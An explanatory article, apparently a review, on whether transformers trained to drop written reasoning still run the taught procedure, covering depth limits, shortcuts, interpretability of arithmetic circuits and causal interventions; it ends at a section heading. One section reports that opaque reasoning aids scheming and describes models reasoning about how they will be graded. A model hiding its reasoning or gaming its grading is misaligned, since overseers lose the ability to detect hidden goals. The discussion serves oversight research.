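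Networks trained on the final state alone failed, while those that wrote out every state learned the task easily. Stepwise deletion often produced networks that gave the right final state immediately, but runs tended either to work very well or to end up close to guessing. In one comparison, on counters modulo 3, 5 and 7, about a third of the runs succeeded when deletions began at the start of the chain, and none did when they began at the end. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that this is because deleting from the start keeps the growing part of the network's calculation at the same position in the text, whereas deleting from the end moves it to a new position at every stage.

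The networks that had absorbed their steps did much worse out-of-distribution, on inputs drawn from a different source than the training examples. For a counter modulo 3, the training inputs were 0, 1 and 2 in equal proportions. Twenty-five such inputs add up to 25 on average, and nearly always to between 13 and 37. The unfamiliar test inputs contained more 2s and added up to 40 on average. A network that writes out every state only ever adds one input to a state of 0, 1 or 2, so it never handles such totals. A network that combines all the inputs at once may have to find the remainder of a total that hardly ever came up in training. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that something like this goes wrong. The parity proof avoids the problem because its built-in function works for any total.

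The deletions themselves seem to cause the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. In runs on counters modulo 3 and 4, that accuracy kept falling as more steps were deleted. By the strict definition of internalization, which allows no exceptions, these networks had not internalized the procedure. Models trained on chains of every length at once did better on unfamiliar inputs when they wrote out all their steps, but models trained by stepwise deletion did not.

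### Shortcuts

Failures on unfamiliar inputs suggest that a network has learned a shortcut, a computation that gives the right answers on the training distribution without following the taught steps. Following the steps internally would take about one layer for each, because every state depends on the one before. But the network can reach the final state in fewer layers by combining inputs before it knows the state. Modulo 10, adding 7 and then 8 has the same effect as adding 5, whatever the counter's starting value. A layer can therefore replace neighbouring pairs of inputs with their combined effect. Sixteen inputs become eight, then four, two and one, so four layers are enough. As Tsilivis and colleagues recount, Liu and others proved in 2023 that every semiautomaton has a shortcut whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Such a shortcut can be right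 on every input, but the network may learn one that is right only on typical inputs.

Tsilivis and colleagues tested which sort of computation training favours by comparing networks of different shapes on a counter modulo 7 with 25 inputs. The networks had 4, 10 or 25 layers, and the shallower ones were wider, so that all had about the same number of weights. The 25-layer networks had room for one step per layer but did badly, and extra width helped more than extra depth. This is only indirect evidence, since deep, narrow networks may be harder to train. But some single-layer networks also succeeded on other counters. One layer can't carry out a long series of dependent steps, so these networks must have combined the inputs in another way.

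Counters modulo 11 and 13 were also harder to absorb than counters modulo 14, 15 and 16, even though those have more states. This difference disappeared when the networks wrote out every state. Tsilivis and colleagues noticed that the difficult numbers were prime. A counter modulo 11 does not split into smaller counters, whereas a counter modulo 10 splits into one modulo 2 and one modulo 5, which a network can run side by side. For example, 7, 8 and 6 add up to 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2 and also when divided by 5. The only number from 0 to 9 with both remainders is 1, so that is the final state.

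They proved that a transformer can represent a counter modulo n using a width proportional to the sum of n's prime-power factors. For 10 this sum is 2 + 5 = 7, and for 11 it is 11. They conjecture that networks need fewer examples to learn the smaller representation. The conjecture fits most of the results but cannot explain why modulo 16 was easier than modulo 11, because 16 is a prime power (2⁴), so its sum is 16.

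### What a fixed number of layers can't do

A transformer cannot carry out some procedures in a single forward pass, however well it is trained, because a longer input gives it more positions to process in parallel but no more layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, therefore treat a forward pass as a shallow circuit, meaning a network of simple logic gates in which the longest path from input to output does not grow with the input.

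They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that shallow circuits can reach on it. For inputs of length *n*, this is the highest possible value of

*P*(circuit's answer = right answer)

among circuits with at most *d* layers of gates and at most *n*ˢ gates. The values of *d* and *s* have to stay fixed as *n* grows. Otherwise, a big enough circuit could simply store the answer to every input.

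The main proof starts by replacing a model's chain of thought with filler that does not depend on what the model wrote. A shallow circuit can produce the filler, and the model needs one more forward pass to answer. Joining these two fixed-depth circuits gives another fixed-depth circuit, so the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling for such circuits. Any accuracy above the ceiling with the original chain must therefore have come from the chain's content. The same limit applies to a model that has absorbed its steps, because it also answers in one pass.

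He and colleagues used a similar argument to show that a shallow circuit cannot write the chain either. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent right on a task where shallow circuits can get at most 50 per cent. If a shallow circuit could closely imitate the model's chains, the model could answer from the imitations and exceed that limit, which is impossible. The distribution of imitations must differ from that of the real chains by at least 0.4, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. So no training method can fit the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of steps without losing accuracy on long inputs.

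The main example is a puzzle about rearranging five objects. Sixty rearrangements use an even number of swaps, and the task is to find the combined effect of a sequence of them. The order matters, and the system can't be split into smaller ones the way a counter modulo 10 can. For long sequences, the best possible accuracy is 1 in 60, the same as guessing. This result depends on an unproven conjecture about circuits that most computer scientists accept.

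Counting tasks are different, because a shallow circuit can add up any number of inputs at once. It can also multiply two numbers of any length, as long as it has more gates for longer numbers. The depth limit therefore doesn't explain why GPT-2 Small could not absorb the whole chain for eleven-digit multiplication. The network may have been too small, or training may have failed to find a solution that exists. The limit also depends on how precisely a network stores its internal numbers. If it stores each one with a small, fixed number of binary digits, however long the input is, its accuracy cannot rise far above 50 per cent even on parity. The proof of this doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture.

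He and colleagues tested these predictions on small transformers. With a written chain, the networks solved the rearrangement puzzle perfectly for sequences of up to 128. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing. They also trained networks to answer without a chain and gave them the correct running result at every position. Two-layer networks could track about the first 8 rearrangements, four-layer networks about 30 and eight-layer networks about 110. The networks must have combined several rearrangements at a time, because they tracked far more than one per layer, but each still lost track eventually.

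Training can also fail on tasks well within the limit set by a network's depth. On a related puzzle that a shallow circuit can always solve, networks that didn't write out their steps got only a quarter of long sequences right. In another test, the networks scored no better than guessing unless they wrote down every running result. Lack of depth can't fully explain this, because four-layer networks had managed about 30 rearrangements in one pass.

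The same caution applies to larger models. He and colleagues gave the rearrangement puzzle in words to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. For sequences of four, it got 62 per cent right when it reasoned in writing and at most 3 per cent when it did not. But without reasoning it did equally badly on a counting task that a shallow circuit can solve. The model had apparently never learned to do either task without written reasoning.

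Nobody knows how well models could learn to solve mathematics problems without a written chain of reasoning, but we can measure how much they rely on one. He et al. replaced the chain with filler on two sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and AIME (a contest for American high-school students). This lowered the accuracy of four models on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points, and that of Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME by 82 points. These models had been trained to reason in writing before answering, so the results don't show how well they could do after retraining to answer directly.

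Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, although at least a third of the shuffled chains still contained the answer.

### How much models now solve without writing

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company began to release in September 2026, can solve many problems without writing out its working. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from that month, reports its results on 31 sets of short-answer problems. The model was instructed to give its final answer as the first token, without planning or checking, and it used no hidden reasoning. It got 100 per cent on an arithmetic set, 97 per cent on school word problems and 77 per cent on competition mathematics. It did far worse on some puzzles in which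 each entry restricts the others, getting 31 per cent on sudoku and 15 per cent on KenKen, a sudoku-like puzzle that involves arithmetic.

The post summarises these results as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its rough estimate for Astra without written steps is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. It also cites an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute of 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

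These numbers are shaky because Astra got nearly everything right on so many of the sets that they no longer show where it starts to fail. The testers therefore added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get none of them right. This reduced the central estimate from 2.5 hours to about 19 minutes. When a reader asked what evidence supported the assumption, the testers replied that Astra already failed at many shorter puzzles, and that other reasonable choices of imaginary problems gave estimates between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. For the sets that could still measure its limits, the typical horizon was only 2 to 3 minutes. Requiring Astra to succeed 80 per cent of the time lowers the overall estimate to about a minute and a half, even though it includes tasks on which the model almost never fails.

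Human times are another source of error. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* made a similar measurement on easy mathematics problems, but used another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate how long each would take a typical AIME contestant. An answer given "without steps" can also take more than one forward pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), which compares short answers with chains of up to 2,048 tokens, notes that even a short answer takes one pass per token. If an answer is long enough, a model could use the earlier tokens to work out the later ones. The test of Astra avoided most of this problem by asking for the answer first.

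Testers can also give a model more positions to work with but no more layers. When they added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem, Astra's score rose by about 12 points, even though the numbers contain no information about the problem. He and colleagues explain that such filler makes a forward pass wider but not deeper, so it can help only with work that the model can do in parallel.

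### The loss of a readable record

Little is lost when GPT-2 Small absorbs the steps of multiplication, because anyone can check its answer with a calculator. The steps matter more when people can't easily check an answer, or when they want to know what a model considered before it acted. Redwood Research describes the ability to reason opaquely as a key risk factor for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Training a model to answer without its chain of thought makes it faster but removes one way for developers to notice scheming.

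The depth limit is some reason to keep reasoning in text, because most language models can get round it only by writing out their intermediate results. He and colleagues also proved that a single pass is enough to get from the finished chain to the answer, because the model itself does this, so all the lengthy computation is in the chain. When they cut off Qwen3-32B's chains halfway through on the 2024 AIME, the model got 33 per cent of the problems right, and the answer already appeared in the half they kept for 38 per cent. When they kept three-quarters of each chain, the figures were 60 and 68 per cent.

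Written reasoning is easiest to check when the steps are small. A second model that reads a chain in one pass can check "48, 360, 408" because each result follows from the problem and at most two earlier results. Stepwise deletion creates jumps over long pieces of work, and the checker cannot confirm the line after such a jump without doing the skipped work itself.

But the depth limit does not apply to tasks that a model can do in one pass. Astra can do a lot of arithmetic in one pass, so if it writes 48 and 360 before 408, it may not have needed them. As models get better at answering in one pass, they can leave out larger pieces of their reasoning and still get the right answer. Someone reading the chain would then see only the parts that were too long for one pass, and perhaps some that the model wrote down anyway.

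The limit also does not guarantee that people can understand what a model writes. The proofs work for any sequence of tokens, including one that means nothing to a human reader. They also work if the model passes on unreadable internal states instead of words, as it does in some of the methods for shortening reasoning. Whether the chain stays in ordinary language depends on how developers design and train the model.

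Developers already use written reasoning to look for problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on what the company calls verbalized metagaming, which includes cases where a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded. Researchers can find this behaviour only when the model writes it down. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning to the card's alignment section that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should take the limits of monitoring into account.

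## Does the trained network run the procedure it was taught?

After a network learns to answer without writing out its steps, it may still compute those steps in its layers, or it may get its answers another way. Deng and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model reasoning without text could develop an internal process unlike a person's. Researchers can check by comparing what the network computes with the procedure they taught it.

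Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, did this for longhand multiplication. They used the stepwise deletion method to train a very small transformer from scratch, with two layers of four attention heads each. (Each head in a layer takes information from its own selection of positions.) The training data were 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers, about 0.1 per cent of all possible pairs. After 13 passes through the data, with all the steps deleted, the network got every test problem right. A network of the same size trained on answers alone got at most about 1 per cent right, as did one with 12 layers. The small answer-only network did get about 81 per cent of the individual digits right, so it had learned part of the task.

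### Multiplying by columns

For 1234 × 5678, longhand gives four rows (9,872, 86,380, 740,400 and 6,170,000), which add up to 7,006,652. The written steps in the training data were rows like these, with running totals. But the answer can also be worked out one column at a time, without any rows.

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that *a*₀ = 4, *a*₁ = 3, *b*₀ = 8, *b*₁ = 7 and so on. The column sum *s*ₖ adds up the products of all pairs of digits whose positions add up to *k*:

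*s*ₖ = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ, for all *i* + *j* = *k*

Adding the carry from the column to the right gives the column's total:

*t*ₖ = *s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁

The last digit of *t*ₖ is the answer digit *c*ₖ, and whatever stands in front of it is the next carry, *r*ₖ. The last three digits of 1234 × 5678 come out like this:

| Column | Products | Column sum | Total with carry | Digit | Next carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
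| Units | 4×8 | 32 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| Tens | 4×7 + 3×8 | 52 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 4×6 + 3×7 + 2×8 | 61 | 66 | 6 | 6 |

The answer therefore ends in 652. Carries make each digit depend on its own column and every column to its right, so the thousands digit depends on ten products.

### What the two layers do

Every number is written backwards, as in Deng and colleagues' training strings, so the network reads 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 8, 7, 6, 5, and writes the units digit of the answer first.

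In the first layer, each head takes nearly all its information from a pair of digits, one from each factor. Different positions in the text collect different pairs and hold them for later. In this example, the position of the 8 collects the pair 2 and 8. The position of the 6 collects two pairs, 3 and 7 with one head and 4 and 6 with another. Multiplying the digits in each pair gives the three products in the hundreds column. When the network is about to write the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer fetch information from these positions. They also fetch the pairs for the tens column, which the network needs for the carry.

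A pupil can work out a carry once and write it down, but a network with only two layers can't, because its second layer can read only what the first layer has left at other positions. The network works out the total of 55 in its second layer, so the next pass can read the 5 it has written but not the total. It therefore has to work out the carry again from the pairs. Bai and colleagues found only faint signs that it goes back as far as 4 × 8 for the hundreds digit. That product makes no difference here, since the total is 52 without its carry and 55 with it, and both carry 5.

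Bai and colleagues describe the stored pairs as partial products, but what a first-layer head puts out is a weighted sum,

*αA*ᵢ + (1 − *α*)*B*ⱼ

where *A*ᵢ and *B*ⱼ are lists of numbers that stand for the two digits and *α* is the share of attention that goes to the first. A sum like this can identify the pair 4 and 7, but it isn't 28. To get 28, the network needs a nonlinear step, which its MLP layers could carry out. Bai and colleagues did not trace that step, and they call their account partial.

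They did find out how the network represents the digit it is about to write. If we plot the activations in the final layer along their three main directions, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism. Digit *n* has roughly the coordinates

cos(2π*n*/5), sin(2π*n*/5), (−1)ⁿ

The first two coordinates place the digit on a circle, at an angle of 72° × *n*, and the third separates even digits from odd ones. The even digits form one pentagonal face of a prism and the odd digits form the other, with 1 opposite 6, 2 opposite 7 and so on. The angle gives the remainder after dividing by 5 and the third coordinate gives the remainder after dividing by 2, the same split as for a counter modulo 10. This code suits the task because numbers with the same last digit, such as 6 and 66, have the same coordinates. A network that can place the total on the prism therefore gets the last digit without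 having to remove the tens.

Functions like these, which repeat at regular intervals, are called Fourier components. Six of them typically account for 99 per cent of the variation across digits in the final layer. They would also account for about 56 per cent of the variation in ten random numbers, because six components can fit much of any ten-point pattern. The pattern in the final layer is therefore real, and the answer-only network showed no similar pattern.

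### How strong is the evidence?

Bai and colleagues tested which digits mattered by changing one digit of a factor at random and measuring how the network's scores for each answer digit changed. In the network that had learned from written steps, the changes followed the arithmetic. For example, changing the 2 in 1234 should affect the answer's hundreds digit and those to its left, but not its last two digits, 52. In the answer-only network, the scores for the middle digits did not change correctly when some of the digits they depend on changed. This explains why the answer-only network fails, but it is weaker evidence of how the successful network works, because any method that always gives the right answer must depend on the same digits.

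Bai and colleagues also used linear probes to predict the column totals, such as 55 and 66, from the second layer's activations. A linear probe is a formula, fitted by researchers, that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If it predicts a quantity well on new examples, the activations contain that quantity in an easily readable form. The errors were much smaller than for the answer-only network. But a probe can get fairly close to a product without any multiplication in the network. For two random digits, a weighted sum of the digits accounts for about 83 per cent of the variation in their product. The probe may therefore succeed partly because the right digits have reached the second layer, whether or not the network has multiplied them yet.

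The account of storing and fetching pairs comes from attention maps averaged over 1,000 problems. These maps show where each head gets its information, but not what the network does with it. A stronger test would be to replace internal values and see whether the answer changes as the account predicts, but Bai and colleagues did not do this.

Their best evidence that the totals matter comes from a second experiment. With answers alone, the network soon learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the hundreds digit, but never the four in between. If it fails because it can't put the column totals together, then training it to produce them should help. Bai and colleagues therefore trained a new network with no written steps and added a second term to its loss:

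Loss = answer loss + *λ* × average of (*z*ₖ − *t*ₖ)²

Here *z*ₖ is a prediction of the total *t*ₖ from the output of a second-layer head, and *λ* is the weight of the second term. For 1234 × 5678 the targets are 32, 55, 66, 66, 40, 20, 7 and 0. This network got 99 per cent of problems right. It stored and fetched pairs much like the network trained on longhand, though one of its heads also took in all the digits it needed at once. A network can therefore learn to multiply without the rows of longhand, but somebody who already knew a method had to supply the totals.

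### What is left of longhand

The network still works from right to left, and it seems to keep the pairs of single digits, the columns and the carries, but not the rows. Longhand finishes 1234 × 8 before starting on 1234 × 70, but the network fills a column by gathering digits from what would be several rows at once. Bai and colleagues probed only for column totals, so a row such as 9,872 could still be present somewhere, but nothing in the attention maps suggests that the network needs it. If the network doesn't form rows, it may have no counterpart to a pupil's mistake of leaving the zero off a row such as 360.

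When the second factor has only one digit, there is only one row, and a network can stay closer to the human method. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, studied a one-layer network with three heads on such problems. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its average. On problems that only required multiplying digits, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.6 when they replaced one head's output, and to no more than 0.6 for either of the others. Another head mattered most for carries, and the third for carries that set off further carries. But the researchers had taken these steps from the way people multiply, and they chose three heads because that number divided the steps most clearly among the heads. With more than three, several heads handled the same step.

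Qiu and colleagues also report a result that is hard to reconcile with Bai and colleagues' failures. A deeper network that wrote its answers from right to left got 99.9 per cent of products of two multi-digit numbers right without training on written steps. Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network also wrote from right to left, but its accuracy stayed at about 1 per cent. Qiu and colleagues may have used up to four times as many different problems, which could partly explain the difference.

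### Procedures that nobody taught

Some networks have learned arithmetic procedures that people can write down, although nobody showed the networks any steps. The best-known example is a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed in 2023. It had learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), networks like this first memorise their training examples and only much later start getting new sums right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. The parts of the general method start to form before the sudden improvement.

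The method treats addition as rotation. On a clock face, where *p* is 12, the hours are 30° apart. To add 3 to 10, turn 90° from 300°, which leads to 390°, or 30°, and the answer is 1. The network represents a number *a* by the pair cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. It then combines the two inputs with rules from school trigonometry, such as

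cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

and gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score almost as much. If *p* is 59 and *k* is 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.994. The network solves this problem by using several circles at once, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. With *k* equal to 3, 17 and 44, for example, the right answer scores 3 in total, while an answer that is off by one scores 0.95 − 0.24 − 0.03, or about 0.7.

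Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a very similar network can learn a different method of modular addition. They called this method the pizza and Nanda and colleagues' method the clock. The clock requires multiplying values from the two inputs together, which attention can do. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network learned the pizza instead.

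The pizza method takes the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies on the line through the centre and 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4, since 16 is 4 on a clock. Every sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, which is like finding the slice of a pizza that a point falls in. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The centre is the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, so the method can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10.

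This weakness gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the methods apart. The score in the pizza method is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers get closer to being opposite. When the researchers isolated a single circle in the network with fixed attention, this formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. That circle alone got 33 per cent of sums right, and three circles together got 91 per cent, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

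So two networks can learn the same sums by different methods, and a small change in design can determine which one a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts one later attempt to extend the clock to other kinds of problem, such as combining rearrangements of objects. Another team then examined networks trained under the same conditions and found a different mechanism. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports addition by trigonometry in an image generator that receives and produces numbers as pictures.

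Modular multiplication looked much messier until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the network turns multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The number 2 is 3² (9, which is 2 more than 7), and 4 is 3⁴ (81, which is 4 more than 77). Multiplying 2 by 4 then means adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1 modulo 7. This is the right answer, since 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The network's activations form a simple pattern of rotations when the numbers are ordered by exponent, but look disordered when the numbers are in their usual order. A network can therefore be a black box because nobody has yet found the right way to describe it.

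### Answers from many rough rules

Large language models pick up arithmetic from ordinary text, and their methods may be less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four such models, mainly Llama 3 8B. This model represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so in "226 − 68 =" it has no separate digits to line up in columns. A few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position. MLP layers in the second half of the network then raise the score of the right answer.

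Most of the model's performance depended on only about 200 units in each of these layers, or 1.5 per cent. Many responded to simple patterns. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose that a second unit raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers between 100 and 160. No single unit is enough to pick out the answer to 226 − 68, but 158 is the only number whose score all three raise. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important units to patterns of this sort. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rough rules that work in no particular order, rather than an algorithm or memorised answers.

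That conclusion may have been too strong. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) re-examined Llama 3 8B and sorted its units by which digit of the answer they affected. For example, a unit that responded to even results went in the ones-digit group, and one that responded to results from 900 to 999 went in the hundreds-digit group. The rough rules could therefore be parts of a method that works digit by digit, although the study was small and its findings are preliminary. The evidence that these units matter is stronger. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that disabling them in earlier experiments severely damaged arithmetic but left many other abilities largely intact. Anthropic's researchers have also found a mixture of approximate and exact calculation in one of the company's Claude models.

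### Do models take silent steps at all?

When a problem has several operations rather than one, a simpler question is whether a model that answers directly works out the intermediate results at all. Yijiong Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, tested this with problems such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1, where the model had to give A immediately. The intermediate results are 3, 5 and 10. Yu fitted a linear probe for each of these values at each layer, using the activations at the last token before the answer.

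One of the two models was Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary language model told to answer without steps. The probes found the starting value and the final answer, but hardly any trace of the intermediate results when there was more than one. Yet the model got 65 per cent of the five-step problems right. Yu suspected that it was guessing from experience. The other model was a version of Mistral 7B that Deng and colleagues had trained by stepwise deletion. Here the intermediate results appeared one after another in successive layers, as if the model were working through the steps in order. In longer problems each result appeared later, and in five-step problems the model ran out of layers before the last two appeared.

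The model that seemed to take the steps did worse than Qwen. It solved 78 per cent of three-step problems but only 5 per cent of five-step ones, while Qwen solved 65 per cent of the five-step problems. When Yu listed the equations in reverse order, the first model's score on three-step problems fell to 14 per cent, and the probes no longer detected the intermediate results. Qwen's score on five-step problems fell to 15 per cent. When Qwen models wrote out their steps, they solved nearly every problem in either order.

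Yu looked only at the last token, but a transformer could work out D while reading the second line and C while reading the third. The effect of reversing the equations suggests that Qwen might do this. In reverse order, the model reads A = B − 1 first and can't work out any values until it reaches E = 8 at the end. If Qwen were guessing from experience, it is not obvious why the order should matter so much, unless reversed lists were rarer in its training data.

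Probes can also miss information that is present. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested whether a probe at the last token could find a digit copied from the question. Across varied word problems, an ordinary probe identified the digit only 12 to 27 per cent of the time, where chance is 10 per cent. But when Merin compared copies of a question that differed only in that digit, a more sensitive probe identified it about 80 to 95 per cent of the time on average, depending on the model, which shows that the digit was present. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a value is missing. This objection is weaker against Yu, whose problems all had the same form, because Merin's ordinary probes identified the digits almost perfectly on problems that differed only in their numbers.

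Successful probes are ambiguous too. Merin could read even an irrelevant colour word from the last token, so a probe for a sum may only be detecting the numbers that go into it. A model also may not use a value that a probe can read. Qwen2.5-7B can complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is" without naming the country. A probe could identify the country at the last token at least 92 per cent of the time, but when Merin replaced the model's entire state there with one from another problem, the answer did not change to match that problem. Merin found that the model had worked out the country and used it at an earlier position, so models can take at least one silent step when they recall facts.

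The evidence for arithmetic is weaker. Kudo and colleagues claimed that language models work out intermediate results only while writing a chain of thought. Merin tested this on two-step sums that a model answered directly, by replacing its internal state at every position between the equation for the intermediate result and the token before the answer. If those positions carried the intermediate result, replacing it should have changed the answer to match. The answer changed this way in at most 0.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 90 per cent when Merin replaced the state at one of the numbers in the question. This fits Kudo and colleagues' claim, although in 8 per cent of cases there were signs that the model might already be carrying the final answer.

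### Steps in internal states

CODI, which replaces written steps with a series of internal states, should give a model more room for silent steps. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a small CODI network on a task in which each step multiplies the running result by a new number, adds 1 and takes the result modulo 50. For example, starting from 7, the inputs 3 and 4 give 22 and then 39. During training, the teacher wrote out every result. The student's internal states contained the intermediate results when the task had two or three steps. When Liang and Pan blocked a two-step network's access to those states as it answered, its accuracy fell to 3.8 per cent.

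With four or more steps, the researchers could find only the last one or two intermediate results in the network's internal states, even in problems with 31 steps. The task allows a shortcut, so this was not simply a failure to learn. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of what happened earlier no longer matters. Of the numbers from 1 to 49, 29 share a factor with 50, and multiplying by any of them erases some information about earlier steps. Usually one of them comes up near the end, so the network can get the answer from the last few inputs and a rough summary of the rest. With a prime modulus such as 41, no step erases anything. The network then became much less accurate, and even the last intermediate result disappeared from its internal states. Tsilivis and colleagues' counters were also harder to absorb when the modulus was prime.

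Larger models may make less use of such states. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the internal states of language models trained in a similar way are faithful, compressed versions of written steps. A simple linear formula could convert the states into approximately the activations a model has when it writes out its steps, and small, deliberate changes to an early state altered more than a fifth of the answers. The states may well resemble the steps of a calculation, but the models reached most of their answers without them, since removing all the states changed only 10.7 per cent of answers. Replacing the states with those from a different problem changed 2.5 per cent, whereas replacing a written chain of thought in the same way changed 95 per cent.

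## How can a claim about a hidden procedure be tested?

Neither right answers nor successful probes can settle which procedure a network runs, so researchers need another test. They propose a procedure, work out how the answer would change if one of its intermediate results were different, and then make that change inside the network to see whether the answer changes as predicted. This test generalizes Merin's method of replacing part of a network's internal state with the same part from another problem.

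### Same answers, different workings

A network could add 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 from the units column to the tens, or by adding 20 to 17 to get 37 and then adding 5. Both methods give the right answer to every sum, so we cannot determine from the network's answers alone which one it uses. We can often infer a pupil's method from her mistakes, but we cannot do this with a network that makes none.

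Networks that perform equally well can differ inside. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 small networks that kept a running parity without error. In each network, they looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carried the parity. A group counted if copying its activations from another sequence changed the answer to match that sequence's more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Six language models with the same architecture also differed when completing sentences such as "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to". All six were at least 98.9 per cent accurate, but one needed three attention heads to carry the answer and the other five needed two. These differences don't prove that the networks used different procedures, because one step can be spread across several units.

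The same researchers also compared a network whose signals go round in loops with a chain in which signals only move forward. They proved that behaviour cannot distinguish the two if an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, no matter how many trials are run. But recording one unit in the middle gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

A successful probe doesn't settle the matter either, because finding information in a model does not explain how the model uses it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) make this general point in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, and Merin's result with the country is an example of it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a unit to a language model that is −1 when the subject of a sentence is a man and +1 when it is a woman, but has no outgoing connections. A probe can read the subject's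 gender from this unit perfectly, yet the unit can't affect any word the model writes. Someone could add a unit for the carry in the same way.

### Swapping the carry

Causal abstraction formally defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Roughly, changing a value in the algorithm must have the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network.

To test whether a network carries, we first write down the proposed algorithm. The carry *v* is 1 if the units digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. Then

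answer = 10 × (sum of the tens digits + *v*) + last digit of the sum of the units

For 17 + 25, *v* is 1 and the answer is 10 × (1 + 2 + 1) + 2 = 42.

Next, we choose the part of the network that supposedly holds *v*, such as one unit in a middle layer. We run the network on 17 + 25, the base problem, and on 31 + 46, a source problem that has no carry. We then rerun the base problem, replace the unit's activation with its value from the source run, and let the later layers finish as usual. If the unit holds the carry, the network should now answer 32, because the algorithm gives 10 × (1 + 2 + 0) + 2 = 32 when *v* = 0. That answer is wrong for both problems, so it is hard to explain unless the later layers used the copied value as a carry of 0.

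Other outcomes would suggest that the unit holds something else:

| What the unit holds | Answer to 17 + 25 after the swap |
|---|---|
| The carry | 32 |
| The whole sum of the units column (7 instead of 12) | 37 |
| The whole answer | 77 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 42 |

A single swap could succeed by luck, so researchers repeat it with many pairs of problems. Let *f*(*x*) be the carry in problem *x*, and let *g*(*x*, *v*) be the algorithm's answer to *x* when the carry is *v*. For a base problem *b* and a source problem *s*, the network should output

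*g*(*b*, *f*(*s*))

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction. If the pairs are chosen at random, a unit that the network ignores would score about 50 per cent. Two random digits add up to 10 or more 45 per cent of the time, so about half the pairs have the same carry in both problems, and for those the algorithm predicts no change. But some pairs with the same carry are worth including. If the source is 28 + 36, the carry is 1 in both problems and the answer should stay at 42. A change to 44 would suggest that the unit holds the sum of the units column, which is 14 in the source.

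### When the carry is spread over several units

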